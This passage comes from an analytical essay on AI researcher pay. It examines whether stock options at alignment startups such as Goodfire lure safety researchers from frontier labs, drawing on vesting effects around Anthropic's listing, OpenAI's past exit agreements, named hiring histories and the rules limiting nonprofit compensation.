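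In a later paper, *The Trouble with Stock Options*, Hall and Murphy saw even more problems with options for lower-level employees than for top executives. Their preferred explanation for why companies granted so many was that boards and managers see options as cheaper than they are. Startups have a better reason to grant options, because they're short of cash. But Goodfire had $150 million of new money in February 2026. A company in that position could ask whether some of its recruits would prefer a higher salary to more options, and the certainty equivalents suggest that many would.

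### Researchers who are already rich

Wealthier researchers discount less for risk. The researcher with $50 million values the startup gamble at $4.4 million, not far below its average payout. She again has a break-even sale price for the company, about $13.7 billion, at which the startup's equity matches the risky lab grant. For someone indifferent to risk, that price is $9.2 billion.

The richer researcher can also more easily afford to choose the startup. When both grants average $6 million, choosing it over the lab means giving up the equivalent of $1.4 million, or about 3% of her wealth, while the researcher with $0.5 million gives up about $4.5 million, or nine times her wealth. If they like the startup's research equally well, the richer one is much more likely to go. But the shares may have little to do with her decision, because an extra few million dollars won't change her life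 whether they come from the startup or the lab.

Her other investments also matter. Cai and Vijh (2005) point out that Hall and Murphy assumed people keep their other money in a risk-free asset. A researcher leaving Anthropic or OpenAI may have most of her wealth in the lab's shares. If AI stocks crash, those shares could lose half their value just as the startup runs out of investors and customers. Someone with $10 million of lab stock should therefore value the startup's options at less than the table's $2.1 million, unless she sells some of the stock first.

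### Researchers who plan to give the money away

Many people in AI safety intend to donate much of what they earn, which gives them a good reason to care less about risk. A person benefits less from the tenth million than from the first, but a charity can use both. For a donor, the wealth in the formula should be all the money going to the cause, of which hers is a small part. If other donors give $500 million, a 25% chance of adding $24 million is worth about $5.8 million by the same calculation, close to its average value of $6 million. A donor can therefore use the break-even table with almost no discount for risk.

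If Anthropic's shares do well, many of its staff will have money to give at the same time, and safety groups may have more money than good projects to spend it on. Money from a startup is therefore worth more to AI safety if it arrives when the labs' shares have done badly. That timing is doubtful, because an AI startup's fortunes depend on the same boom. A donor who thinks the next few years matter most should also place less value on a payout that might take six years to arrive.

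Anthropic's program for matching shares that staff give to charity could outweigh all of this. If a lab matched every donated share one for one and a researcher gave away her whole $6 million grant, charities would get $12 million. For her startup shares to do as much good, given a 25% chance of success, the startup would have to sell for $18.3 billion, instead of $9.2 billion without the match. A cap on the match would lower that figure, so a donor comparing the two offers would need to know the lab's cap and whether the startup would match donations too.

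## Does valuable lab stock keep researchers at the labs or free them to leave?

A researcher who leaves a lab keeps her vested stock and loses the rest. When the share price rises, her unvested stock gives her a bigger reason to stay. But her vested stock also becomes more valuable, and once she can sell it, the salary at her next job matters less to her, which economists call a wealth effect.

The balance depends mostly on when a researcher joined. The table shows four imaginary Anthropic employees on the day of the November 2026 listing, with all amounts before tax. The first two received $6 million of stock when they joined, vesting evenly over four years. The other two have finished vesting their original grants and have since received $6 million of new stock (a refresher grant). Each has $0.5 million in other savings.

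| Employee | Vested stock | Unvested stock | Unvested stock compared with everything else she owns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined that day | $0 | $6 million | 12 times as much |
| Joined in February 2026 | $3.8 million | $16.6 million | 3.9 times as much |
| Joined four years ago | $30 million | $6 million | about a fifth |
| Early employee | $100 million | $6 million | about a seventeenth |

The new hire's unvested stock should be the main influence on her decision, since she has no lab wealth to live on and moving to a nonprofit would cost her $6 million over four years. But another lab could offer her a similar grant, so the stock gives her more reason to stay at the labs in general than at Anthropic.

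The February recruit has a financial reason to stay at Anthropic rather than move to another lab, because her stock has risen 3.4-fold since she joined. Staying for the remaining 39 months of vesting would bring her $16.6 million, while a new $6 million grant from a rival lab would bring her $4.9 million over the same period. She would be the hardest of the four for an alignment startup to hire.

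After four years, the wealth effect should usually be stronger, making it easier for researchers to leave. The employee in the third row can live well on $30 million whatever her next employer pays, though Anthropic could give her a new reason to stay with a much larger refresher grant. For the early employee, $6 million is a negligible amount, and she will probably choose her job for the work and the people. Startups and nonprofits can both hire her more easily than before, and neither needs to offer her shares.

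Most of Anthropic's staff are probably closer to the top of the table. The investor Paul Kedrosky estimates that the median employee has been there for roughly nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). He based this on the company's age and rapid hiring, without access to staff records. If the estimate is right and grants vest evenly over four years, half the staff have vested less than a fifth of their first grant. Lab stock could then be keeping most employees at the company while freeing the few hundred who own much of the wealth to leave.

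### When vested stock doesn't free people

The table is based on the assumption that money matters less to people as they get richer, but this is much less true of people who plan to give it away. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and careers. Unvested stock may therefore keep some of the people alignment startups most want to hire at the labs long after it would have stopped keeping other millionaires there.

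Vested stock frees researchers to leave only if they can sell it. An OpenAI employee who owns millions of dollars of shares but can't sell them in a tender offer still needs a salary.

Anthropic's lock-up doesn't take shares away from people who leave, and former employees were included in the first release. But it could make leaving expensive for someone whose grant requires her to exercise her vested options soon after quitting. Suppose she holds 10,000 options at the average exercise price of $2.91. With shares at $83 and a 45% tax rate on the gain, she needs about $390,000 for the exercise price and the tax. Selling 10% of the shares raises only $83,000. After the company reports its 2026 results, she can sell another 35%, which brings her total to about $374,000. That is nearly enough, so she has a good reason to stay until then.

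### People who gave up equity to leave

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months there. He told Axios that employees had to stay six months before any stock vested, so he left with none (Mills, 2026, *Scoop*). "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. He still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer.

The size of Coxon's Anthropic grant isn't public. On a $6 million grant with even vesting, two more months of work would have secured $750,000, and he could have stayed to earn the rest. He was evidently willing to leave without his unvested stock, whatever it was worth, and the OpenAI stock he already owned may have made that easier.

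Coxon's resignation is weaker evidence about recruiting for alignment startups. He worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (Deutscher, 2026). He left because he feared that AI systems would soon be able to improve themselves, and he accused the labs of gambling with people's lives. On the day of Anthropic's listing, he spoke at a protest outside its headquarters. Nothing he has said about leaving suggests that another company's shares attracted him.

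Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, took the rarer step of putting vested equity at risk. He refused to sign the company's exit agreement even though he believed he would lose his stock, which he estimated made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

Other researchers, especially from Google, have quit over safety after years of work. Mills presumes that their stock had vested by then. If so, they left once quitting cost them less, though they may also have taken years to lose confidence in their employer.

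These cases can't show how strongly stock keeps people at the labs in general, because news stories tend to cover the researchers who give up a fortune on principle. There may be many more who look at their vesting schedules and stay another year without anyone reporting it.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Kokotajlo's stock was at risk because OpenAI had tied it to what former staff said about the company. OpenAI employees held profit participation units, which gave them a claim on the company's profits instead of ordinary shares.

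In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement forbidding them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives or to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, which Piper thought was likely worth millions of dollars.

Nondisclosure agreements are common in Silicon Valley, but companies rarely threaten to take back equity that has already vested. Under OpenAI's terms, a researcher who left could keep her vested equity only if she stayed silent, and this condition never expired.

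Former staff had been noticeably silent before the report. Saunders, who had managed a four-person team at OpenAI studying the inside of language models, resigned in February 2024 and later announced it on the Alignment Forum. When a reader asked why he was announcing it now, he replied, "No comment." Another commenter had noticed that other former employees were silent too, and correctly guessed that a secret agreement was the reason.

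The agreement also forbade former staff to interfere with OpenAI's relationships with current or prospective employees, investors and suppliers. Under a broad reading, an alignment researcher who left to found a competing research startup could have put her OpenAI equity at risk by telling investors why the labs' safety work was inadequate or by hiring former colleagues.

After Piper's report, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and wouldn't do so if people refused to sign. The company told former employees that it wouldn't cancel their vested units. It also removed the nondisparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it unless OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them.

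Some people doubted that the release was as wide as it sounded, because few former employees publicly confirmed it. Piper was confident it was real because around half a dozen former staff she had spoken to earlier told her they had since been released. People who had signed before 2019 didn't reliably receive the notice but could get released by asking. Piper said the exceptions for mutual agreements included Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, and probably the Anthropic leaders who had come from OpenAI.

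People disagree about how much the threat changed anyone's behaviour. One former employee who had been bound by such an agreement argued that enforcing it would have looked terrible for OpenAI, so its effect depended on how constrained people felt, and some may never have noticed the clause. Critics replied that outsiders can't tell whether a former employee is silent because of a contract or because she has nothing bad to say. Both points are reasonable, and the second matters more if the former employee goes on to evaluate OpenAI's models or advise a government about the company.

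By 2026, senior researchers were openly criticising their employers without leaving. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that the best researchers have enormous leverage because they are so scarce, and that their perks include favourable vesting schedules. More than 1,000 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google backed a petition called "pacing the frontier". Several of Coxon's colleagues endorsed his concerns and stayed at Anthropic.

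Wealth can free a researcher to object from inside a lab as well as to leave it. If she wants to be heard, that can make her harder for an alignment startup to hire. An OpenAI investor told Axios that AI chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep their top researchers. But the freedom to object has limits, because researchers can still be fired, and people who are fired normally lose their unvested stock. OpenAI fired three employees in October for allegedly mishandling sensitive information.

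### What happened after other companies listed

Economists have studied whether people leave after their employer goes public. But companies choose to list, often when they are already changing, so departures might have risen even without the listing.

Bernstein (2015), in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, studied US companies that filed to go public between 1985 and 2003, of which roughly 1,500 went ahead and about 320 withdrew. Companies are more likely to withdraw if the Nasdaq falls in the two months after they file, and a fall in the whole market has little to do with the quality of any one company's research. Bernstein used those market swings to separate the effect of going public from the differences between companies that do and companies that don't. Patent records showed where inventors worked and how often later patents cited their inventions.

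Going public made inventors about 18% more likely to leave. The companies' patents also received around 40% fewer citations, partly because the inventors who stayed did less influential work. But the companies also hired new inventors and bought technology from outside, so they hadn't given up on innovation.

The inventors may have left because they were rich, or because their work had become less interesting. Bernstein's results give some support to the second explanation. The drop in patent quality was smaller at companies whose chief executive also chaired the board and so was probably better protected from shareholder pressure. That pressure could lead inventors to leave even if they hadn't made any money.

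*Going Entrepreneurial? IPOs and New Firm Creation* (Babina, Ouimet and Zarutskie, 2017) is more relevant to where lab researchers might go. It uses US Census records that link workers to their employers, and again compares completed listings with withdrawn ones. Going public led more employees to leave for startups but didn't change how many left for established companies. If employees had left because they were tired of their jobs, departures to established companies should have risen too.

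Their preferred explanation is the wealth effect. Employees with stock grants became richer when the company listed, so they could risk joining a startup or put money into founding one. This is the best evidence that valuable stock at one company can help other, riskier companies recruit its staff.

Neither study covers a company quite like Anthropic. The method is most informative about companies that would have gone public in a good market and withdrawn their offerings in a bad one. Those companies were far smaller, and few of their employees can have made the tens of millions of dollars that some Anthropic staff have, so the wealth effect should be stronger at Anthropic. But Anthropic staff could already sell shares for cash in February 2026, and they sold less than investors wanted to buy. Those who needed money to start something new could have left then.

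The inventors in Bernstein's study are also only a rough match for alignment researchers. A safety researcher might leave sooner if she thinks shareholders will push the lab to take more risks, or stay for access to the most capable models, which few startups could match. Based on these studies, a listing will probably lead to some extra departures, but the evidence isn't enough to estimate how many alignment researchers will leave. Census data also count moves to startups of any kind, such as leaving Anthropic to build accounting software, and most of these startups don't work on alignment.

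### Anthropic since November 2026

Palazzolo published *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* on the day of the listing, and startup recruiters were presumably asking the same question. After two weeks of trading, there is little evidence either way.

One of the few names in the news is Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. He had announced his departure without naming a new employer, and Sina's *Anthropic刚上市就遭 “失血”！Claude Code核心再传跳槽OpenAI* (2026) repeated a rumour that he was joining OpenAI. The rumour began with an X account that tracks moves between labs. Even if it is true, a product engineer moving to a rival lab is not evidence that lab wealth sends alignment researchers to startups.

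Even a strong wealth effect might produce few departures this soon. Non-founder staff have been able to sell at most 10% of their holdings. People also need time to find a job or start a company, and those who have already decided to leave may be waiting for a vesting date or an annual bonus.

The next chance to test this is the second full trading day after Anthropic reports its 2026 results, probably in February or March 2027, when staff can sell another 35%. They will be able to raise more cash that week, while their unvested stock stays about the same. A jump in departures soon afterwards would therefore suggest a wealth effect, or that option holders had been waiting to pay their tax. Annual bonuses could produce a similar jump, so researchers would need to compare it with other years and other labs.

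The lock-up should end around November 2027, based on the roughly one-year schedule MarketWatch describes. People who joined in 2023 will finish vesting a standard four-year grant during 2027, while someone who joined in February 2026 won't finish until February 2030. If unvested stock is what keeps people at Anthropic, those hired in 2023 should start leaving at a higher rate during 2027, but newer recruits shouldn't. Refresher grants could blur this difference, and outsiders can't see who has received them.

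A falling share price would change who is easiest to hire. If the price dropped to $40, an early employee would still be rich, but someone who joined at $83 would have less to lose by leaving, because a new employer could offer her a fresh grant at current prices.

The most useful thing to record is where researchers go when they leave the labs. If those made rich by vested lab stock leave for nonprofits such as METR about as readily as for alignment startups, their existing wealth is what enables them to leave, and the startups' shares add little. If they choose startups much more often, the shares may be part of the reason, but so may the investor funding that pays for a startup's computing and staff.

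## Whom have equity-paying alignment companies actually hired?

If shares draw alignment researchers out of frontier labs, companies that offer them should employ people who quit a lab job to join. Hires from nonprofits or universities don't test this, because those employers pay much less than labs and offer no stock for a startup to compete with. Hiring someone who had already left a lab is also weak evidence, because she left for another reason.

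Goodfire is the best company to check because interpretability is its main business and it has hired several well-known people in the field. It has also grown quickly. *Goodfire raises $7M seed* (Deng, 2024) reports that Lightspeed Venture Partners led its first round, for $7 million, in August 2024, two months after the founding. Menlo Ventures led a $50 million round in April 2025, which Anthropic joined. Contrary Research puts the valuation in that round at $200 million, the figure used in the earlier grant calculation. B Capital led the February 2026 round, at a valuation of $1.25 billion.

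The table sorts Goodfire's three founders and 15 other staff by their last known employer.

| Last employer | Number | People |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier lab or its parent company | 3 | Tom McGrath (Google DeepMind), Nick Cammarata (OpenAI), Owen Lewis (Google) |
| Nonprofit | 3 | Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Lucius Bushnaq (Apollo Research) |
| University | 6 | Leon Bergen (UC San Diego), Thomas Fel, Ching Fang and Ekdeep Singh Lubana (Harvard), Jack Merullo (Brown), Raphaël Sarfati (several universities) |
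| Other | 6 | Eric Ho and Dan Balsam (RippleMatch, a recruiting startup), Mark Bissell (Palantir), Myra Deng (Two Sigma, an investment firm), Atticus Geiger (an independent research group), Michael Pearce (a training programme) |

Some of these entries have stronger evidence than others. *Alumni*, a page from Harvard's Kempner Institute, directly records Fel's move to Goodfire. The evidence for Sarfati is The Org's directory entry *Raphaël Sarfati*, which describes physics research at several universities but doesn't date it. Latent Space's podcast episode *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab* gives the backgrounds of Bissell, an engineer, and Deng, who runs product.

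The count is also incomplete. Goodfire's company page describes its team without naming anyone, and the company doesn't say where at least ten other people who have signed its posts used to work. Venture Capital Access Online's *AI Lab Goodfire Raises $150M at $1.25B Valuation* (2026) reproduces a company press release that mentions engineers from OpenAI and Google, so the true number from labs is probably higher than three. But startups like to advertise their most impressive recruits, so former lab employees probably make up a smaller share of the whole staff than of the people named in public.

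In autumn 2025, Goodfire also offered three-month training fellowships to early- and mid-career researchers and engineers, and the best fellows had a chance of a permanent job. It especially wanted good engineers who were new to interpretability (Goodfire, 2025). Few of those engineers would have been choosing between Goodfire and a multimillion-dollar package for alignment work at a lab.

### Three people from the labs

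McGrath left DeepMind at least two months before Goodfire was founded in June 2024. He worked there from 2019 to late 2023, according to his own biography in *Thomas McGrath*, published by MATS, a programme that trains alignment researchers. Contrary Research instead reports that he left Google in March 2024 to join South Park Commons, a community for technologists deciding what to do next.

Goodfire's 2026 funding announcement says that McGrath led a team at DeepMind but believed that "doing his life's work meant going all in on Goodfire", which suggests that he left to join the company. According to Contrary Research, he left first, then decided to start a company that would make interpretability useful, and later met Ho and Balsam, who had similar ideas. The prospect of owning a large part of a company may well have helped persuade him to leave. But a founder's stake is many times larger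 than an employee's grant, so his choice is weak evidence of whether 0.3% of a startup would persuade a researcher to leave DeepMind.

Cammarata had also left his lab, OpenAI, some time before he joined Goodfire. Deng's August 2024 announcement quotes him praising the Goodfire team and calls him "formerly at OpenAI", but doesn't list him as a member. He had joined by April 2025, when Menlo Ventures' *Leading Goodfire’s $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think* listed him among Goodfire's researchers. He was an author of a paper on automatically explaining neurons that OpenAI published in May 2023, so he probably left OpenAI in the 15 months after that.

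Of Goodfire's named staff, Lewis is the best evidence for the recruiting claim. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, Ho says that Lewis was a senior staff research scientist at Google working on coding agents and "came over" to lead some of Goodfire's research. This sounds like a direct move, and Lewis would have given up future grants of Alphabet stock, which is easy to sell.

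But Lewis worked on making models better at programming. Ho presents him as one of several senior scientists from other fields who came to see interpretability as one of the most important problems to work on. Hiring him may be better for AI safety than moving an alignment researcher between employers, since it added someone to the field and took someone away from capabilities research. Still, none of the 18 is a clear case of Goodfire hiring an alignment researcher directly from a frontier lab.

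Supporters of equity could reasonably object that this sets the bar too high. A researcher who quits OpenAI can join Anthropic a month later. If she stays outside the labs because a startup offers her shares, equity has achieved part of what its supporters want, even though it had nothing to do with her resignation. Cammarata could surely have gone back to a lab. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Altman was particularly interested in his work during OpenAI's talks with Goodfire.

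The timing also fits this argument. Cammarata's terms aren't public, but he was on the team by April 2025, so his first shares were probably priced at or below that round, before most of Goodfire's rise in value. Equity should have been most likely to sway the people who joined then.

### Three people from Apollo

Sharkey is the clearest case of Goodfire drawing a well-known researcher away from another employer. He signed Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024) as chief strategy officer in December 2024, and a paper from late January 2025 still listed his Apollo email address. He was at Goodfire by the April round. Given the short gap, he almost certainly left Apollo for Goodfire.

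Apollo, which Sharkey had co-founded, was a nonprofit when he left. It became a public benefit corporation only in January 2026 (Apollo Research, 2026). His move therefore shows that a startup can outbid a nonprofit, which was already accepted.

It isn't clear that equity drew Sharkey from Apollo to Goodfire. The December update says that Apollo's leaders spent much of their time raising money and would like to pay "less uncompetitive salaries". It also argues that the field needs an organisation outside the frontier labs to improve interpretability methods and look for their flaws. Apollo wanted to become that organisation and was looking for a large funder, but had only about nine months of money in hand. A few months later, Sharkey was working at Goodfire, an independent interpretability company that had just raised $50 million. A higher salary and a secure research budget, both of which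 Goodfire could have offered without equity, would be enough to explain the move.

Braun, Sharkey and Bushnaq all moved from Apollo to Goodfire. In *About me*, Braun describes himself as a founding member of Apollo and its lead engineer, and before that a research engineer at Conjecture, an alignment startup in London. MATS's *Lee Sharkey* lists the same path for Sharkey, from Conjecture to Apollo to Goodfire. Bushnaq now leads a Goodfire mentoring group with Sharkey, according to MATS's *Lee Sharkey, Lucius Bushnaq*. At Apollo they had been developing a way to break a network's weights into simple parts, each doing one job, and they continued that work at Goodfire. Pearce also worked with Sharkey, in the MATS programme's summer 2024 cohort, according to MATS's *Michael Pearce*.

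Sharkey and people who had already worked with him account for four of the 18. Sharkey and Braun have now worked together at a startup, a nonprofit and another startup. The startups could offer shares and the nonprofit could not, so colleagues and a shared research plan explain this pattern much better than shares do.

Their Apollo colleague Stefan Heimersheim, who had worked on the same methods, joined the nonprofit FAR.AI in 2025 and left for Google DeepMind in February 2026, according to FAR.AI's *Stefan Heimersheim*. Whether Goodfire made him an offer isn't public. If it did, he chose an employer with no equity, and later one with very liquid equity.

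Goodfire may also have lost Levon Avagyan to a nonprofit. FAR.AI's *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025) lists Avagyan as joining its research staff in the same quarter as Heimersheim. Avagyan is named on an April 2025 Goodfire post, but may have been a collaborator rather than an employee.

### Other companies' founders

The companies usually mentioned with Goodfire have quite different histories. This table covers only founders because these companies name few of their other staff. Thinking Machines Lab shows what can happen to a startup with far more money than Goodfire, though it isn't an alignment company.

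| Company | Founders | Last employer was a frontier lab | Known to have left for OpenAI or Meta by January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjecture | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Goodfire | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Safe Superintelligence | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Thinking Machines Lab | 6 | 6 | 3 |

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour started Conjecture in 2022 with venture capital. Leahy had worked at Aleph Alpha, a German AI company. He and Black knew each other from EleutherAI, then a volunteer group that built open language models, and Alfour came from blockchain software. Conjecture shows that a for-profit alignment company can start without founders from frontier labs. Such a company can also lose researchers to an employer that has no shares, as Conjecture lost Sharkey and Braun to Apollo.

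Safe Superintelligence's leading scientists came from OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever, who had co-led OpenAI's team for aligning future superhuman systems, left in May 2024 and announced the new company in June. His co-founders were Daniel Levy, also from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, who was best known as an investor. The company says its only product will be a safe superintelligence, which makes it closer to a frontier lab with no product yet than to an alignment startup.

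Sutskever had also voted to remove Altman in November 2023 and then reversed himself, so he had reasons to leave OpenAI unrelated to equity. Like McGrath, he was creating the equity rather than being recruited with it.

Gross left Safe Superintelligence for Meta in 2025, even though investors had valued the company at $32 billion by April, which should have made his shares very hard to give up. Sutskever announced in July that Gross's last day had been June 29. Meta had reportedly tried to buy the whole company before hiring him. Gross's vesting terms aren't public, but on a standard schedule starting at the company's launch, he would have just passed the one-year cliff and kept a quarter of his stake. If so, vested stock may have made it easier for him to leave, as it can for lab veterans. Because Gross wasn't an alignment researcher, his departure is poor evidence of how they respond to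 equity.

Thinking Machines Lab had a harder time. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, unveiled it in February 2025 and raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation later that year. The six people usually listed as its founders had all last worked at a frontier lab. One of them, John Schulman, had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in August 2024 to focus on alignment, then left for Murati's company about six months later. Lilian Weng had led safety work at OpenAI but left OpenAI before Murati's company launched.

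Schulman may be the best-documented example of an alignment researcher leaving a frontier lab for a startup. But he joined one that trains general models, as a founder and chief scientist, so his move gives less support to the case for alignment startups. A well-funded startup can clearly hire from the labs if it offers big enough equity stakes and enough computing power, but an alignment startup with $50 million can't make many offers like that.

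Half of Thinking Machines' founders left within a year. Andrew Tulloch went to Meta in October 2025, and in January 2026 OpenAI rehired two other founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, along with a researcher, Sam Schoenholz. Fortune (2026) suggests that staff may see options in young labs as riskier than stock in Google, Meta, OpenAI or Anthropic. Google and Meta had offered AI researchers large packages that vested early and that recipients could sometimes cash out within months, while OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing stock market listings. A former OpenAI researcher in touch with Thinking Machines staff told Fortune that the departures "have more to do with money than otherwise".

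This is the most direct statement about pay in any of these cases, but it is second-hand and anonymous, and it concerns people leaving a startup. Murati announced that her company had parted ways with Zoph, so he may not have left simply for a better offer. Still, the researchers had first-hand experience of both kinds of equity, and several of them chose the lab's.

### How much do the shares explain?

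Goodfire attributes its hiring to conviction. In its 2026 funding post, the company says its staff believe interpretability is the most important technical problem of their generation, and that they left startups and nonprofits they had founded and put academic careers on hold. McGrath is the only person in this account who gave up a job at a lab, which fits the count above.

Ho, Goodfire's chief executive, told the Sequoia podcast that many of his researchers joined because they think the field needs an independent view. A lab's interpretability team mostly studies the lab's own models, whereas Goodfire can work on models of DNA, images and language from many developers. Ho didn't mention pay, but that doesn't show that shares were unimportant. A chief executive talking to a venture capital firm is unlikely to say that his scientists came for the money, and the scientists would have little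 reason to say so either.

Apollo's conversion is slightly more informative, since its leaders had recruited without equity. In their announcement, they mention the wish to scale up, growing demand, investors, a product team and new safeguards for the mission, but not the chance to pay staff in shares. If equity had been the main thing they lacked, they would probably have mentioned it.

Distrust of an employer is another common reason for leaving a lab. It was decisive for Coxon and Kokotajlo, but neither went to work for an alignment startup, so people who leave out of distrust don't necessarily join another company with investors. Computing power is mostly a reason to stay, because the labs have far more of it. For researchers who want computing power, the money a startup has raised probably matters more than the shares it offers.

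Research on other industries also suggests that startup employees care about more than pay. In *Fire in the belly?* (2018), Henry Sauermann analysed survey data on more than 10,000 research and development workers at US companies. Startup employees cared less about salary and job security than employees of established companies did, and more about independence and responsibility. They also produced more patents, which Sauermann linked partly to their greater willingness to take risks.

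Surveying people already in their jobs can't show whether startups attract such people or make them that way. For *Can Technology Startups Hire Talented Early Employees?* (2024), Michael Roach and Sauermann therefore asked 2,394 science and engineering PhD students about their preferences before they entered industry, then followed them into their first industry jobs. Able students who already wanted to work at a startup were the most likely to end up at one. They accepted about 17% less pay, and the gap was widest for the most able.

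This means alignment startups can hire excellent people without matching a lab's pay. But if recruits accept lower pay because they like the work and the independence, a nonprofit could offer them much the same thing, which weakens the argument for equity.

The gap in AI is also much bigger than 17%. Suppose a researcher would earn a $400,000 salary at either employer. OpenAI's average stock grant would bring her pay to $1.9 million a year. A startup grant of $0.6 million over four years would bring her pay to $550,000 a year, or 71% less, even before she discounts the options for risk. Roach and Sauermann studied new graduates with ordinary job offers, so their results don't show how many people would accept a cut that large.

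The startups could answer the question much better. Goodfire presumably knows how many lab researchers it has made offers to, how many accepted, and what reasons the others gave for declining. It could compare recruits who got large grants with those who got small ones, or let candidates trade shares for salary and record what they chose. If lab researchers regularly chose shares over more cash, that would be much better evidence that equity attracts them than any list of impressive hires.

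## Can nonprofits recruit from frontier labs without equity?

A US charity has no owners, so nobody can hold shares in it. To keep its tax exemption under section 501(c)(3) of the Internal Revenue Code, it must not let its earnings flow to insiders such as founders and directors, and it must not serve private interests more than incidentally. The law sets no maximum for staff pay but requires it to be reasonable, which means roughly what similar employers would pay for similar work.

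The same rules protect a charity's other property. When Apollo Research became a public benefit corporation in January 2026, the new company couldn't simply take over the nonprofit's research, so it had an outside firm value the intellectual property and then bought it from the nonprofit at that price. Luthien, another AI safety organisation, cited the purchase when it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation too. Other nonprofits that want to pay staff in shares could do the same, but donors generally can't deduct gifts to a company from their taxes.

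### The limits on nonprofit pay

Section 4958 of the tax code penalises excessive pay to people with substantial influence over a charity, such as its chief executive, mainly by taxing the recipient. If a charity pays its chief executive $800,000 when $600,000 would have been reasonable, she owes a tax of 25% of the $200,000 excess, or $50,000, and must return the excess with interest. If she doesn't return it in time, she owes another 200%, or $400,000. Board members who knowingly approved the pay can owe 10% of the excess between them, up to $20,000.

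Most researchers have no such influence, so this tax rarely affects them. Even a research director hired from a lab has some protection, because the tax doesn't apply to a fixed salary in the first contract of someone who had no influence over the charity before signing. The charity must still keep the director's pay reasonable to keep its tax exemption.

A board can protect itself by having members without a conflict of interest approve the pay in advance, using data on what comparable employers pay, and record their reasons at the time. The tax authority must then presume that the pay is reasonable unless it has evidence to the contrary. The data may come from for-profit companies, so a nonprofit could cite salaries at OpenAI. It is less clear whether it could also cite $1.5 million a year in stock, because the regulations refer to "similarly situated" employers, and a nonprofit with a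 few dozen staff doesn't much resemble a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

In *On Meeting the Legitimate Needs of Mid-Career Talent*, Schons considers this paperwork a nuisance but not a serious obstacle, since large philanthropic organisations already pay well. Open Philanthropy has paid senior program officers $250,000 to $400,000, and the chief executive of CEPI, which funds vaccine development, earns more than $800,000.

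Charities may also pay bonuses, as long as total pay stays reasonable. A nonprofit could promise $400,000 to a researcher who stays for four years, which would give her much the same reason to stay as a vesting schedule. But the bonus couldn't grow to $8 million, as equity might.

Under section 4960, a nonprofit also owes a 21% tax on whatever it pays an employee above $1 million a year. The tax used to cover only the five highest-paid employees and some of their predecessors, but Congress extended it to all employees from 2026. If a nonprofit paid a researcher $1.9 million in cash, to match a $400,000 salary plus OpenAI's average stock grant, it would owe $189,000 in tax. The law therefore makes it expensive to match a lab's pay but doesn't clearly forbid it.

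### What nonprofits and governments offer

METR, which tests how dangerous AI models could be, advertises unusually high pay for a nonprofit. In 2024 it offered research engineers $180,000 to $420,000. By March 2026, METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Research* listed a range of $250,000 to $450,000 for researchers, with possibly "much higher" pay for exceptional people. *METR DFIR Role* (Ottenheimer, 2026) reports that in September METR advertised a cyberforensics job at $402,048 to $578,583. These are different jobs, so the figures don't cleanly measure how fast METR's pay has risen.

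Governments pay much less than frontier labs. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) compares base pay for senior technical staff at two public bodies with pay at the European offices of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. The company figures come from the salary websites Glassdoor and Levels.fyi, so they are less certain than official pay scales.

| Employer and job | Annual pay |
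|---|---|
| EU AI Office, senior technical | $52,000 to $109,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute, senior technical | $126,000 to $175,000 |
| AI companies' European offices, senior technical | $241,000 to $422,000, plus stock |
| Goodfire, research scientist | $200,000 to $400,000, plus options |
| METR, researcher | $250,000 to $450,000 |
| METR, cyberforensics | $402,048 to $578,583 |

Some company jobs in Europe paid more than $724,000 before stock. EU officials pay an EU tax instead of national income tax, so the gap in take-home pay is smaller than the gap in the table, but still very large. The AI Office also hires slowly and has to balance its staff across member states. It had 125 staff in late 2025, against a target of 140. The UK institute pays better and can offer researchers priority access to national supercomputers, which few nonprofits or young startups could match.

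METR describes its base salaries as "competitive with top AI labs" on its *Careers* page. That seems fair, but a lab employee's stock can be worth several times her salary. Someone who earns $1.9 million a year at OpenAI in salary and stock would take a 76% cut to join METR at $450,000, or a 70% cut at $578,583. METR also matches retirement contributions up to 8% of salary, which barely changes the comparison.

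Not every safety nonprofit pays like METR. Apollo's leaders considered their own salaries uncompetitive when it was still a nonprofit.

Nonprofits do have one legal advantage in hiring. Nonprofit research organisations can sponsor someone for an H-1B, the main US work visa for skilled staff, without entering the annual lottery that companies must enter for most new H-1Bs. METR tells applicants that it can probably sponsor a visa this way, which could help it hire someone from DeepMind's London office. The advantage matters less for a researcher who already has an ordinary H-1B at a US lab, because she can usually move to a startup without entering the lottery again.

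### Cash in place of startup options

A nonprofit can compete with an alignment startup without matching a lab's pay. It has to offer enough extra cash to make up for the startup's options, which cautious people value at much less than their average payout.

The earlier example of a Goodfire-like startup gives a rough idea of the amount. The researcher's 0.3% grant would most likely pay nothing, but its average payout was about $1.0 million. Using the same formula for risk as before, and spreading the value over four years, a nonprofit would need to add this much to the startup's salary:

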